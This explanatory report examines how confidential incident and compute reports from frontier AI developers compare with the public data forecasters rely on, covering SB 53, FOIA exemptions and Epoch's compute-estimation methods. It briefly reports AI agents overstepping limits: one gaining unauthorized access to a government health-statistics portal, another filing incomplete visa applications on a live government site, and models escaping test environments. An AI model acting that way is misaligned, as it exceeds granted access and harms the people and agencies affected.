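# Confidential AI Developer Data and Public Forecasting

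## What developers report, and the rules that keep it confidential

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws in California and the European Union require them to tell public authorities about accidents involving their models and some of the risks they have found. The US federal government asks for similar information, but no statute requires developers to provide it. Most of what officials receive stays confidential. Trend researchers, who work outside both government and the developers, rely on public data to forecast AI progress. They estimate how fast published figures are growing and project that growth forward to judge what AI systems will be able to do in later years.

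Suppose a developer tells a regulator that it used 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to train its newest model. A forecaster who studies the growth of training runs needs that number. The official who holds it may lack the power to release it, or may be allowed but not required to do so. A formal request from the forecaster may also fail on any of several legal grounds. The information gap is the difference between what officials can know from confidential reports and what outsiders can know from public sources. Its size varies a good deal with the kind of data and the rule under which the developer provided it.

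### What a forecaster could learn from each kind of data

The number in that example is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP) and use it to measure how much effort a developer put in. If two comparable models used C1 and C2 operations and appeared t years apart, compute grew by a factor of (C2/C1)^(1/t) a year. A developer whose largest run went from 10^26 to 9 × 10^26 FLOP in two years tripled its compute each year. These figures, together with a series of test scores, help a forecaster distinguish progress due to larger training runs from progress due to better methods.

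Lawmakers already use training compute to decide which companies a rule covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples: thresholds of 10^26 FLOP in an executive order by President Biden, since rescinded, and 10^25 FLOP in the EU AI Act. Knowing only that a developer has crossed a threshold is of little use for forecasting, because calculating a growth rate requires the actual figure. An official who knows only that a training run exceeded 10^26 FLOP cannot tell whether it was just above that level or ten times larger.

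Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, because it has to budget for it, whereas evaluation results exist only after development and effects on society only after deployment. A regulator who received compute plans could therefore see a change in the compute trend well before anyone could infer it from a released model. The same figure, published two years later, would still improve the historical record but would be much less useful for forecasting.

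Evaluation results are scores on tests of what a model can do, such as finding vulnerabilities in software. They measure capability more directly than compute does, if evaluators run the same test in the same way on successive models. Outsiders most lack scores for unreleased models. These scores are connected to data on internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. If the delay between internal use and public release grew from two months to eight, a chart of public models would show a slowdown that had not happened inside the laboratories.

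AI's share of AI research is how much of a developer's research and engineering AI systems do. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe recursive self-improvement as the point at which AI fully automates AI research and development, and warn that it could cause very rapid gains in capability. A forecaster who saw the share rising would have reason to give less weight to a projection that assumes constant growth, although progress may not speed up if other constraints, such as access to chips, limit the work.

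Forecasters can use data on spending on chips, data centers and staff to estimate how long growth can last, since a training budget that triples every year must eventually exceed what a company's revenue and investors will cover. Of the items developers report, spending is also the most likely to become public some other way, because publicly traded companies have to publish accounts.

When a model breaks out of a test environment, the incident proves that a model of that date could do so. This sets a minimum for estimates of capability, but it is weak evidence of how fast capability is growing. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to files on an Australian government health-statistics portal. OpenAI identified the breach in August, in a retrospective review of 50 petabytes of data, and told the Australian government on September 10, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI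 backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* (2026). A count of June's incidents made in July would have missed it. The number of known incidents rises with what models can do, but also with how hard people search, how many agents are in use and how broadly "incident" is defined.

Most safety laws nevertheless collect reports of events of this kind. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarizes the two most developed regimes, California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice. Both require developers to report after something has gone wrong, so a year without incidents would produce no incident reports even if training compute had tripled. Under SB 53's one scheduled requirement, large developers send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This comes closest to a regular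 series, but the summaries describe judgments about risk, which are harder to plot over time than compute or test scores.

In November 2026, a panel convened by California Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If developers repeated these disclosures on a fixed schedule and with a fixed definition, the figures would track AI's part in AI research over time. The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature acts on them.

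### Trade secrets, records exemptions and classification

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors do not know it, and that its owner takes steps to keep secret. A developer might claim this protection for its training methods or for the compute behind an unreleased model. An authority can generally still collect the information, but the protection limits what it may do with it afterward, because publication permanently destroys the secret. SB 53 lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, also requires state officials to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security before they pass reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

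Freedom-of-information laws, by contrast, let anyone request a record that a public authority holds, and the authority must release it unless an exemption applies. Some exemptions cover a type of information, so an official can black out the sensitive lines and release the rest. California's exemption for frontier AI instead covers whole documents. Incident reports, reports on internal-use risk and reports by protected employees are all exempt from the state's Public Records Act. A forecaster who wants one harmless number from an incident report therefore can't use the Act to get it, even by showing that the number is not a trade secret. The exemption does not settle how much officials may publish on their own initiative.

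Governments classify information, or formally restrict it, when they judge that its release would damage national security. A company can publish its own trade secrets, but if government testers examine its model and the government classifies their findings, the company's consent is not enough to make those findings public.

### Publishing, reporting in confidence and sharing by choice

These barriers matter most once an official has the information. The law can require a developer to publish information or to report it confidentially to an authority that is forbidden, or not required, to pass it on. California's SB 53 does both. Before deploying a frontier model in the state, a developer must publish a transparency report that covers the model's intended uses, a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. The bill text that Sidley hosts also calls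 for a mechanism through which large developers can "confidentially submit" their internal-use summaries. The same company therefore gives one account of its risks to the public and another to the state, and a trend researcher cannot compare the two.

When sharing is voluntary, the developer chooses what to share, with whom and when. OpenAI promised Singapore in October 2026 that it would alert affected agencies immediately once it was confident that an incident had occurred, but it did not commit to a deadline. Anthropic told the US government that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website during testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a White House task force afterwards announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and then put an official in charge of designing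 a process for doing so. The word "must" overstates the legal obligation, because Congress had yet to pass a federal AI law when CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* appeared in October 2026.

The public has still learned more about recent incidents from voluntary disclosure than from the mandatory channels. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), people learned of them from independent researchers, the developers, companies that AI agents had breached, and government evaluators. These disclosures give forecasters real and often detailed information, but an increase from one year to the next may only mean that companies became more willing to disclose.

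The main regimes combine these arrangements in different proportions. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

| Regime | Recipient | Content | Public output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | State Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents; summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Safety frameworks and transparency reports, with redactions | Kodama and Chen; Future of Privacy Forum |
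| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | State authorities | Safety incidents | Safety frameworks | Kodama and Chen |
| European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice | European AI Office | Serious incidents, their causes and the remedies | Summaries of training data | Kodama and Chen; Bommasani and colleagues |
| US federal government | White House task force; government testers | Incidents; models for testing before release | None that an AI statute requires | Hoefer; The Straits Times |

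### The arguments for closed and open reporting

The most familiar reason for confidentiality is competition. A rival who learns a developer's methods or compute can copy what worked and avoid what failed. Security is another reason, since a precise description of a weakness helps an attacker who reads it before the developer fixes it. A third is frankness, because staff who expect to see their report in a newspaper may write less, or may decide that the event did not meet the definition.

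NASA collects confidential aviation safety reports for the Federal Aviation Administration, and Bommasani and colleagues cite this system as an example of confidentiality encouraging people to come forward. They also cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse vaccine reactions, so a legal duty to report may not be enough to produce complete records. GovAI recommends that governments pilot safe harbors, which would give developers some legal protection in return for early and candid reports.

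Publication, on the other hand, allows scrutiny by journalists, academics and civil society groups, who often notice harms before regulators with few staff do. It also allows independent checks of what developers, who are interested parties, say about their own models. And it improves the forecasts that legislators and others use to make decisions that take years to carry out. Bommasani and colleagues draw a parallel with energy companies, which did not fully share with policymakers what they knew about the effects of fossil fuels on the climate, so outsiders had to plan with less evidence than the industry had.

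Newsom commissioned the California Report in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill. Its approach of trusting developers to disclose information while giving others the means to verify it later shaped SB 53. The California Report acknowledges that transparency can conflict with privacy, security, trade secrets, free expression and innovation. But it argues that the AI industry has not reached the "Pareto frontier", the point at which any gain in one of these values requires a loss in another, so companies could disclose much more with little or no harm to the other values.

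The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on what they disclosed. The average was 34% for training data, 31% for risk mitigations and 15% for the effects of models after release. These scores show that companies disclosed little in 2024, but not that they could have disclosed more with little burden or risk. For that, the report relies on separate principles for security, reporting work and trade secrets. Companies can publish general descriptions of risk while holding back specific vulnerabilities until someone has fixed them. Much of the information already exists for internal use, which limits the work of reporting it. A developer also gives up little by publishing trade secrets that its competitors already know.

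Most of the argument over training compute depends on that last principle. If rival laboratories can already estimate one another's training runs to within a factor of two, from chip purchases and from staff who change jobs, then secrecy mainly withholds the figure from the public. If they cannot, publishing the figure may reveal something valuable about a developer's methods. Outsiders cannot easily tell which is true, and developers have an interest in claiming that their rivals cannot make such estimates.

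The report does not pursue this point because forecasting was not its main concern. It calls for more transparency in five areas: data acquisition, safety practices, security practices, testing before deployment, and downstream impact. It discusses training compute elsewhere, as a way to decide which companies a law should cover. For commercial information that is too sensitive to publish, the report proposes disclosure to the government, which it considers low-risk if officials can keep the data secure. This would help regulators, but forecasters would still lack the information. The report's proposals on incident reporting would allow somewhat wider sharing. Agencies might share anonymized findings with other developers, and the report lists the public as a possible recipient of summaries of common incidents.

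## What outside researchers can and cannot see

In the early 2020s, trend researchers could often look up how much compute had been used to train a model. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, an early large language model, listed the training compute for each size of the model, up to about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP for the largest. This changed in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and left its size, hardware and training compute out of the technical report, citing competition and safety.

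Some companies kept publishing information about their training compute. Inflection reported 10^25 FLOP when it announced Inflection-2, and in 2024 Meta gave enough detail about Llama 3.1-405B for anyone to calculate the figure. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that researches trends in AI, has a list of 33 models, up to mid-2025, that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made 19 of them, and Epoch gives no figure for eight of those 19, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its nine high-precision estimates are all for models from other developers, such as Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance and xAI.

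Developers have also stopped publishing details that outsiders could use to calculate compute. For the most capable models, the missing details now include parameter counts (the number of adjustable values in a model), dataset sizes and training duration, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. According to the United Nations University's summary of the report, the companies concerned include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and reported parameter counts have stayed near a trillion for three years while independent estimates of training compute kept rising. Reported counts may have stayed flat only because the companies with the largest models no longer disclose them.

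The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies disclose least about training data, training compute, and how people use their models and the effects of that use. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which in 2025 added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But some companies did become less open. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google published its documentation for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned the delay. AI21 Labs, a smaller developer, rose from second-to-last in the index in 2023 to first in 2025.

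### How Epoch AI estimates training compute

When a developer doesn't report its compute, Epoch prefers to count the operations. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a formula for standard language models:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that the model processes during training, including repeats. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For these models, N counts only the parameters used per token, so an outsider needs to know more than the total size.

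If the size is secret, Epoch can work from the hardware instead:

C = number of chips × training time × peak speed of each chip × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is typically 30–50% in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another. OpenAI wrote in 2020 that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train, or 2,500 days of work for one Nvidia V100 chip. At 125 trillion operations a second and 30% utilization, this comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch had to assume both the utilization and the number format, which matters because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. For the medical model MedBERT, the unknown format and related settings could change the estimate by a factor of four.

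Researchers can also estimate compute from spending. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Mistral Large from its known training cost and the price of renting chips. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the number of operations. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and that training took 90 to 165 days.

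When all of this is missing, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score using models with known compute, then reads off the compute that corresponds to the model's score. The final estimate is the median across all available benchmarks. When Epoch tested the method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Epoch does not use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because their scores also depend on how much compute they use while answering. Researchers also cannot use these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because the estimates are derived from those scores.

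Epoch labels a figure "Confident" if it is 90% sure the figure is within a factor of 3 of the true value, "Likely" if within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" if within a factor of 31. Its documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because Epoch had only secondhand reports of the hardware and training time.

Two methods of estimating training compute can give quite different answers for the same model. Epoch's list, which relies on benchmark scores for several closed models, puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A rough calculation from the middle of Epoch's own hardware ranges (63,000 chips for 122 days, at 10^15 operations a second and 40% utilization) gives about 2.7 × 10^26, four times as much. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so the two estimates put GPT-4.5 on opposite sides of the threshold. When the law passed,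 *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) had to cite outside analysts' estimates to say which companies had crossed the threshold.

### GPT-5 and the closed models of 2026

Outside researchers can work out some things about GPT-5's training compute but have to guess at others. GPT-5 very likely used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). No earlier GPT model had used less than its predecessor. Training compute had grown about a hundredfold with each generation, and the publication *Transformer* calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue that trend. Epoch's analysis compares the two models but gives no FLOP figure for GPT-5.

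Epoch's explanation relies on the difference between pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and post-training, in which the developer refines it for particular tasks. Most developers used to spend about 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made post-training much more productive. Epoch's rough estimate, based on limited data, is that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. A model that had cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train might now need only $20 million for pre-training and the same $2 million for post-training.

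OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI chose not to because experiments on a larger model take more time and compute, and because Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. This is plausible, but Epoch is inferring OpenAI's motives.

Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5's smaller training run was not a sign that OpenAI was cutting back. Most of the money went to experiments and other work outside the final run, while Epoch's "training compute" covers only the final run. It is also unclear how to count a large model that writes training data for a smaller one. A law that required developers to publish their training compute would therefore need to define the term carefully, or companies could report figures that aren't comparable.

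Estimates for the closed models of 2026 are much less formal. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A LessWrong comment on *My picture of the present in AI* suggests about 10^27 FLOP each for Anthropic's Mythos and a model code-named Spud. The calculation starts from the 1–2 gigawatts of computing capacity that each leading company had in late 2025 and assumes that 300 megawatts, enough for about 200,000 H100 chips, went to the training run. Three months at 40% utilization then gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

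*Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, also on LessWrong, gives the same figure of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and links it "probably" to Mythos 5. The agreement adds little confidence if both estimates come from the same reasoning. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the run used 300 megawatts, half that, or twice that. An error of a factor of three would put Mythos between 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP, less than Grok 4, and 3.9 × 10^27, nearly eight times Grok 4's total. The estimate is therefore compatible with both no growth since mid-2025 and very fast growth.

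### Why errors hide recent changes most

Suppose training compute actually grows 5x a year, and a researcher estimates it at the beginning and end of a period. Each estimate may be off by up to a factor of 3, the bound for Epoch's best grade. If the first estimate is three times too high and the last is three times too low, total growth will look one-ninth of its true size, or nine times its true size if the errors are reversed. Over t years, the researcher could measure annual growth anywhere between 5 ÷ 9^(1/t) and 5 × 9^(1/t). If each estimate may be off by a factor of 10, the 9 in these formulas becomes 100.

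| Length of series | Measured growth per year, estimates off by up to 3x | Measured growth per year, estimates off by up to 10x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.56x to 45x | 0.05x to 500x |
| 2 years | 1.7x to 15x | 0.5x to 50x |
| 4 years | 2.9x to 8.7x | 1.6x to 16x |
| 6 years | 3.5x to 7.2x | 2.3x to 11x |

With a two-year series, outside researchers can't tell whether compute is less than doubling or growing fifteenfold each year. A six-year series with the same errors still gives them a usable estimate, because the error is spread over more years of growth.

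These are worst cases. If the two errors are independent, they are unlikely to be both large and in opposite directions, and the 90% range narrows to about 2.3x to 11x for two years and 3.9x to 6.5x for six. Researchers also use many models instead of two, and they can use published figures for the early years. Epoch's estimate for frontier language models since 2020 is 5x a year, with a 90% range of 4x to 6x. An error that affects every estimate equally doesn't change the estimated growth rate, but an error that begins when companies stop reporting can be mistaken for a change in that rate.

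Suppose growth was 5x a year for four years and then fell to 2x for the next two. Compute would have grown 2,500-fold in total, or 3.7x a year on average. A researcher could measure that same average even if growth had stayed at 5x throughout, so the slowdown could easily go unnoticed. It matters a great deal for the forecast, because two more years at 5x would multiply compute by 25, while two more at 2x would multiply it by only 4. Missing data therefore obscure recent changes much more than long trends. Two accurate figures from the same company, two years apart, would show whether its growth had slowed, and an official may already have them in a confidential report.

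### Unreleased models and AI's share of AI research

Large training runs require chips, buildings and electricity, which leave physical traces, but a model that only a company's own staff use may leave no public trace. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice specifies what developers should make public about such models.

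Under one proposal, developers would publish their internal models' scores on a few benchmarks relevant to AI research at every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They would also state what share of their internal computing goes to these models, averaged over a month, and whether the models typically work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days. Researchers who study trends could compare these reports over time to see whether progress inside a company had moved ahead of its public products.

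Competitors would read these reports too. They might learn of a new training run long before the release, or speed up their own automation when they saw a rival shift computing power to internal research. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could delay publication, give the sensitive details only to regulators or auditors, and publish normalized figures. Normalized figures suit forecasting well because a company could set its first figure at 100 and report later ones relative to it, which would let outsiders calculate the growth rate without learning how much computing power the company has. Competitors would still see the shift to internal research, so normalization does little to reduce the risk of a race.

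Anthropic has published one series of this kind. Its R&D Automation Index, described in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, tracks the share of the company's AI research and development that its model Claude "leads". That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. "Leads" means that Anthropic grades the work AL4 on its scale, and humans still supervise Claude at that level.

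Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. Outsiders cannot repeat them because they don't have the records of the work. A model might rate a similar model's work too generously, and if Anthropic switched rating models between February and August, the switch could account for some of the rise. But the increase is too large for moderate errors to explain. Even if half of the work in the August figure did not deserve its grade, the share would still have grown more than tenfold in six months.

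It is harder to say what the rise means for the speed of progress, because Claude may have taken over the easiest quarter of the work or the quarter that used to delay everything else. Charnock and colleagues cite another figure from Anthropic, a mean 4x productivity gain among staff using Mythos Preview. This is closer to a measure of speed, but it concerns the output of individual employees, and a company's research may not speed up fourfold if experiments still have to wait for chips.

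### Satellite images, chip sales and leaks

Outsiders can measure the industry's total computing power fairly well. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Researchers noticed this slowdown without confidential reports. It limits how long training runs can keep growing 5x a year, because they would take up a growing share of the world's new chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, so there is still some room for that share to grow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* points out that if the leading companies come to use most of it, their growth will depend more directly on chip production.

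A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so researchers can use satellite images and building permits to see some future capacity before any model uses it. Epoch estimates that the largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, and expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

Estimates for individual companies are less certain. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI is the only leading developer to have directly disclosed its power capacity over time. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in those two years, because newer chips do more work for the same power. For Google DeepMind, Epoch estimates only that it probably used the equivalent of 1.0 to 2.5 million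 H100 chips at the end of 2025, because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between DeepMind and its other businesses.

A company's total computing capacity is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and serving customers. Epoch estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. Epoch also calculates that a company with a million H100 chips could either carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once or put most of those chips into a single much larger run. A satellite image would not show which it had chosen. Financial accounts, such as those in Anthropic's stock-market filing, would not show this either if they don't separate training from other uses.

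Leaks sometimes reveal how a developer splits its compute spending. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's 2024 spending come from documents that OpenAI gave investors and journalists later saw. They showed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving models and $1 billion for research compute, spread over several years. Epoch AI cautions that the documents date from September 2024, so they relied on projections for the last quarter, and that nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes training from research. A leak can correct an estimate for one year, but researchers can't count on another leak with the same definitions the next year.

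### The case for relying on public benchmarks

Forecasters may not need most of this information. They usually want to predict capability, which public tests measure directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. The best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links the acceleration to reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts. It found the acceleration in published scores, without access to data on developers' training compute.

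METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In March, METR corrected its method, lowering its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

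Training compute would have been a worse guide to capability in these years. If OpenAI had published the figure for GPT-5, a forecaster who expected capability to follow training compute would have predicted a weaker model than GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that different kinds of training produce different gains in capability from the same compute. Total compute becomes less informative as developers move compute from one kind of training to another.

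This is a good argument for forecasts of the next year or so, as long as the tests can still measure the best models. METR said in May 2026 that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, and it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Public scores also leave out progress in models that companies have not yet released.

Longer-term forecasts depend on why capability is growing. If larger training runs caused most of the recent gains, then chip production and money limit how long those gains can continue. If better methods caused them, progress could continue even if chip production slows, or stop when researchers run out of ideas. Both explanations can fit the same benchmark scores, so a forecaster needs to know how much compute was used in training, or at least how fast that amount is growing, to tell them apart.

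## US federal reporting and classified testing

For about a year, the US government could demand some of the information that forecasters lack. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. These requirements, in Section 4.2, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to provide information about industries that matter to national defense.

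### What companies had to report in 2024

The text in the Federal Register (2023) gives reporting thresholds for Commerce to use until it set its own. Developers had to report a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological sequence data. Owners had to report a cluster if its machines were in a single data center, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. About 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips can reach that speed, and at 40% utilization they would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month.

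Developers had to describe their current and planned training, who held each model's weights (the numerical values a model learns in training) and how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The order did not explicitly list training compute, although Commerce could have asked for the figure as part of a company's training activities. Owners of computing clusters had to report the location and total computing power of each one. If officials had published just the size of the largest cluster each year, forecasters could have worked out an upper limit on the size of the next training run without satellite images.

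The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. The White House said that month that Commerce was already requiring reports, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). In September the bureau proposed to follow the survey with quarterly reports. The proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), would require a company to notify the bureau by the 15th of January, April, July and October of any training run or cluster above the thresholds that it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer.

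Officials would have learned about planned models long before the public did. If a company planned to start a four-month training run in September and release the model the following April, it would have notified the bureau by April 15, a year before outsiders could test the model or estimate its compute.

The proposal also addressed some of the differences in definition that make public estimates hard to compare. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as Epoch AI's formula does, and defined training to include both pre-training and post-training. But it had no rule for counting a large model that writes training data for a smaller one. For clusters, the bureau raised the network threshold to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data center, so a company could not avoid reporting by spreading a cluster over several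 sites.

The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The proposal promised confidentiality for everything companies submitted, so they did not need to request it. Industry groups also objected to the work involved. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) that the bureau had not justified quarterly reports and should ask for annual ones. The think tank ITIF warned in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) that open-source projects could not easily comply, because their contributors often work informally and across borders. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, Chaudhry (2024) asked for broader quarterly reports, a confidential channel for workers and a registry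 of chips. Annual reports would have been less work, but officials would have waited a year for a second figure and two years to see whether growth had changed.

None of these proposals took effect. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before the bureau had finalized the rule. The government had a survey that could serve as a baseline, but not the quarterly series that would have measured growth from it.

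The bureau included no survey results in its public notice. It estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds, a surprisingly wide range given that it had surveyed the industry eight months earlier. It also said that all or virtually all models in use were below the 10^26 threshold, citing a list that Epoch AI had compiled from public sources, so the notice added nothing about training compute to what Epoch had already published. The officials may have wanted to avoid revealing anything from the survey, or they may have found a public source easier to cite.

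The law did not require so much caution. In December 2024 the same bureau published findings from a survey under the same Act on how widely US companies used older types of computer chips. Those findings combined answers from many more companies, which makes any one company's answers harder to work out.

### Asking for the 2024 reports

A trend researcher could use the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law on access to government records, to ask Commerce for the training compute in each survey response and the total computing power of all the clusters that companies reported. Although Trump revoked the order, Commerce still holds the records and must release them, or any part it can reasonably separate, unless one of the Act's nine exemptions applies.

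Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. Commerce would cite section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act, which forbids officials to publish information they collect under that section if the president considers it confidential or the company asks for confidential treatment. Officials who deliberately break this rule can go to prison for up to a year. The president can lift the restriction only by finding that secrecy would be contrary to the interest of national defense, so the researcher could not win by showing that a figure was harmless or that the public would benefit from it. A president who wanted better public forecasts could make that finding, for example by arguing that chipmakers and power companies need to know how fast demand is growing.

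The Freedom of Information Act applies only to existing records, so the researcher cannot make Commerce add up the clusters if nobody there has done so. If a total exists, the researcher could argue that a sum over a dozen companies is not information that any of them supplied. Commerce could reply that each company can subtract its own figure from the total and learn something about its rivals.

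Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. From 1974, many courts required an agency to show that releasing such commercial information would probably cause substantial harm to a company's competitive position. The Supreme Court dropped this requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food-stamp payments. The Court ruled that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is necessary.

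This ruling makes old compute figures much harder to obtain. Suppose Commerce has the figure for a model that OpenAI retired two years ago. Under the earlier test, the researcher could have argued that rivals had since trained much larger models and would gain nothing from the figure. Now Commerce can probably withhold it because OpenAI has always kept it private. Meta could not claim the same for Llama 3.1-405B, because it published the details behind that model's compute.

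Since 2016 an agency may withhold an exempt record only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. Judges have disagreed about what counts as harm under Exemption 4, so the researcher might use this rule to request an old figure that a company had provided voluntarily. The rule would not help with the 2024 survey, because section 705(d) forbids release. Separately from the exemptions, companies can argue that forced publication of their trade secrets violates the Constitution.

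### What the government can classify

Commerce could refuse the researcher's request under Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act only if the records were properly classified. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the rules for classification. An authorized official must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that release could reasonably be expected to cause. The information must also belong to one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, intelligence methods, and scientific matters or system vulnerabilities related to national security. Officials may not classify information to hide a violation of the law, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

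The order also applies only to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it, which usually excludes a private company's own data. For example, OpenAI owns its internal record of how much compute it used for a model and can publish that record at any time. Government lawyers might argue that Commerce controls the copy in its files, but classifying that copy would not stop OpenAI from publishing the original.

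Results from the government's own tests are different because the government produced them. Anthropic employees with security clearances could not disclose their model's score in a classified test by the National Security Agency (NSA). They could run a similar test themselves and publish that score, as long as they did not use classified material to design the test.

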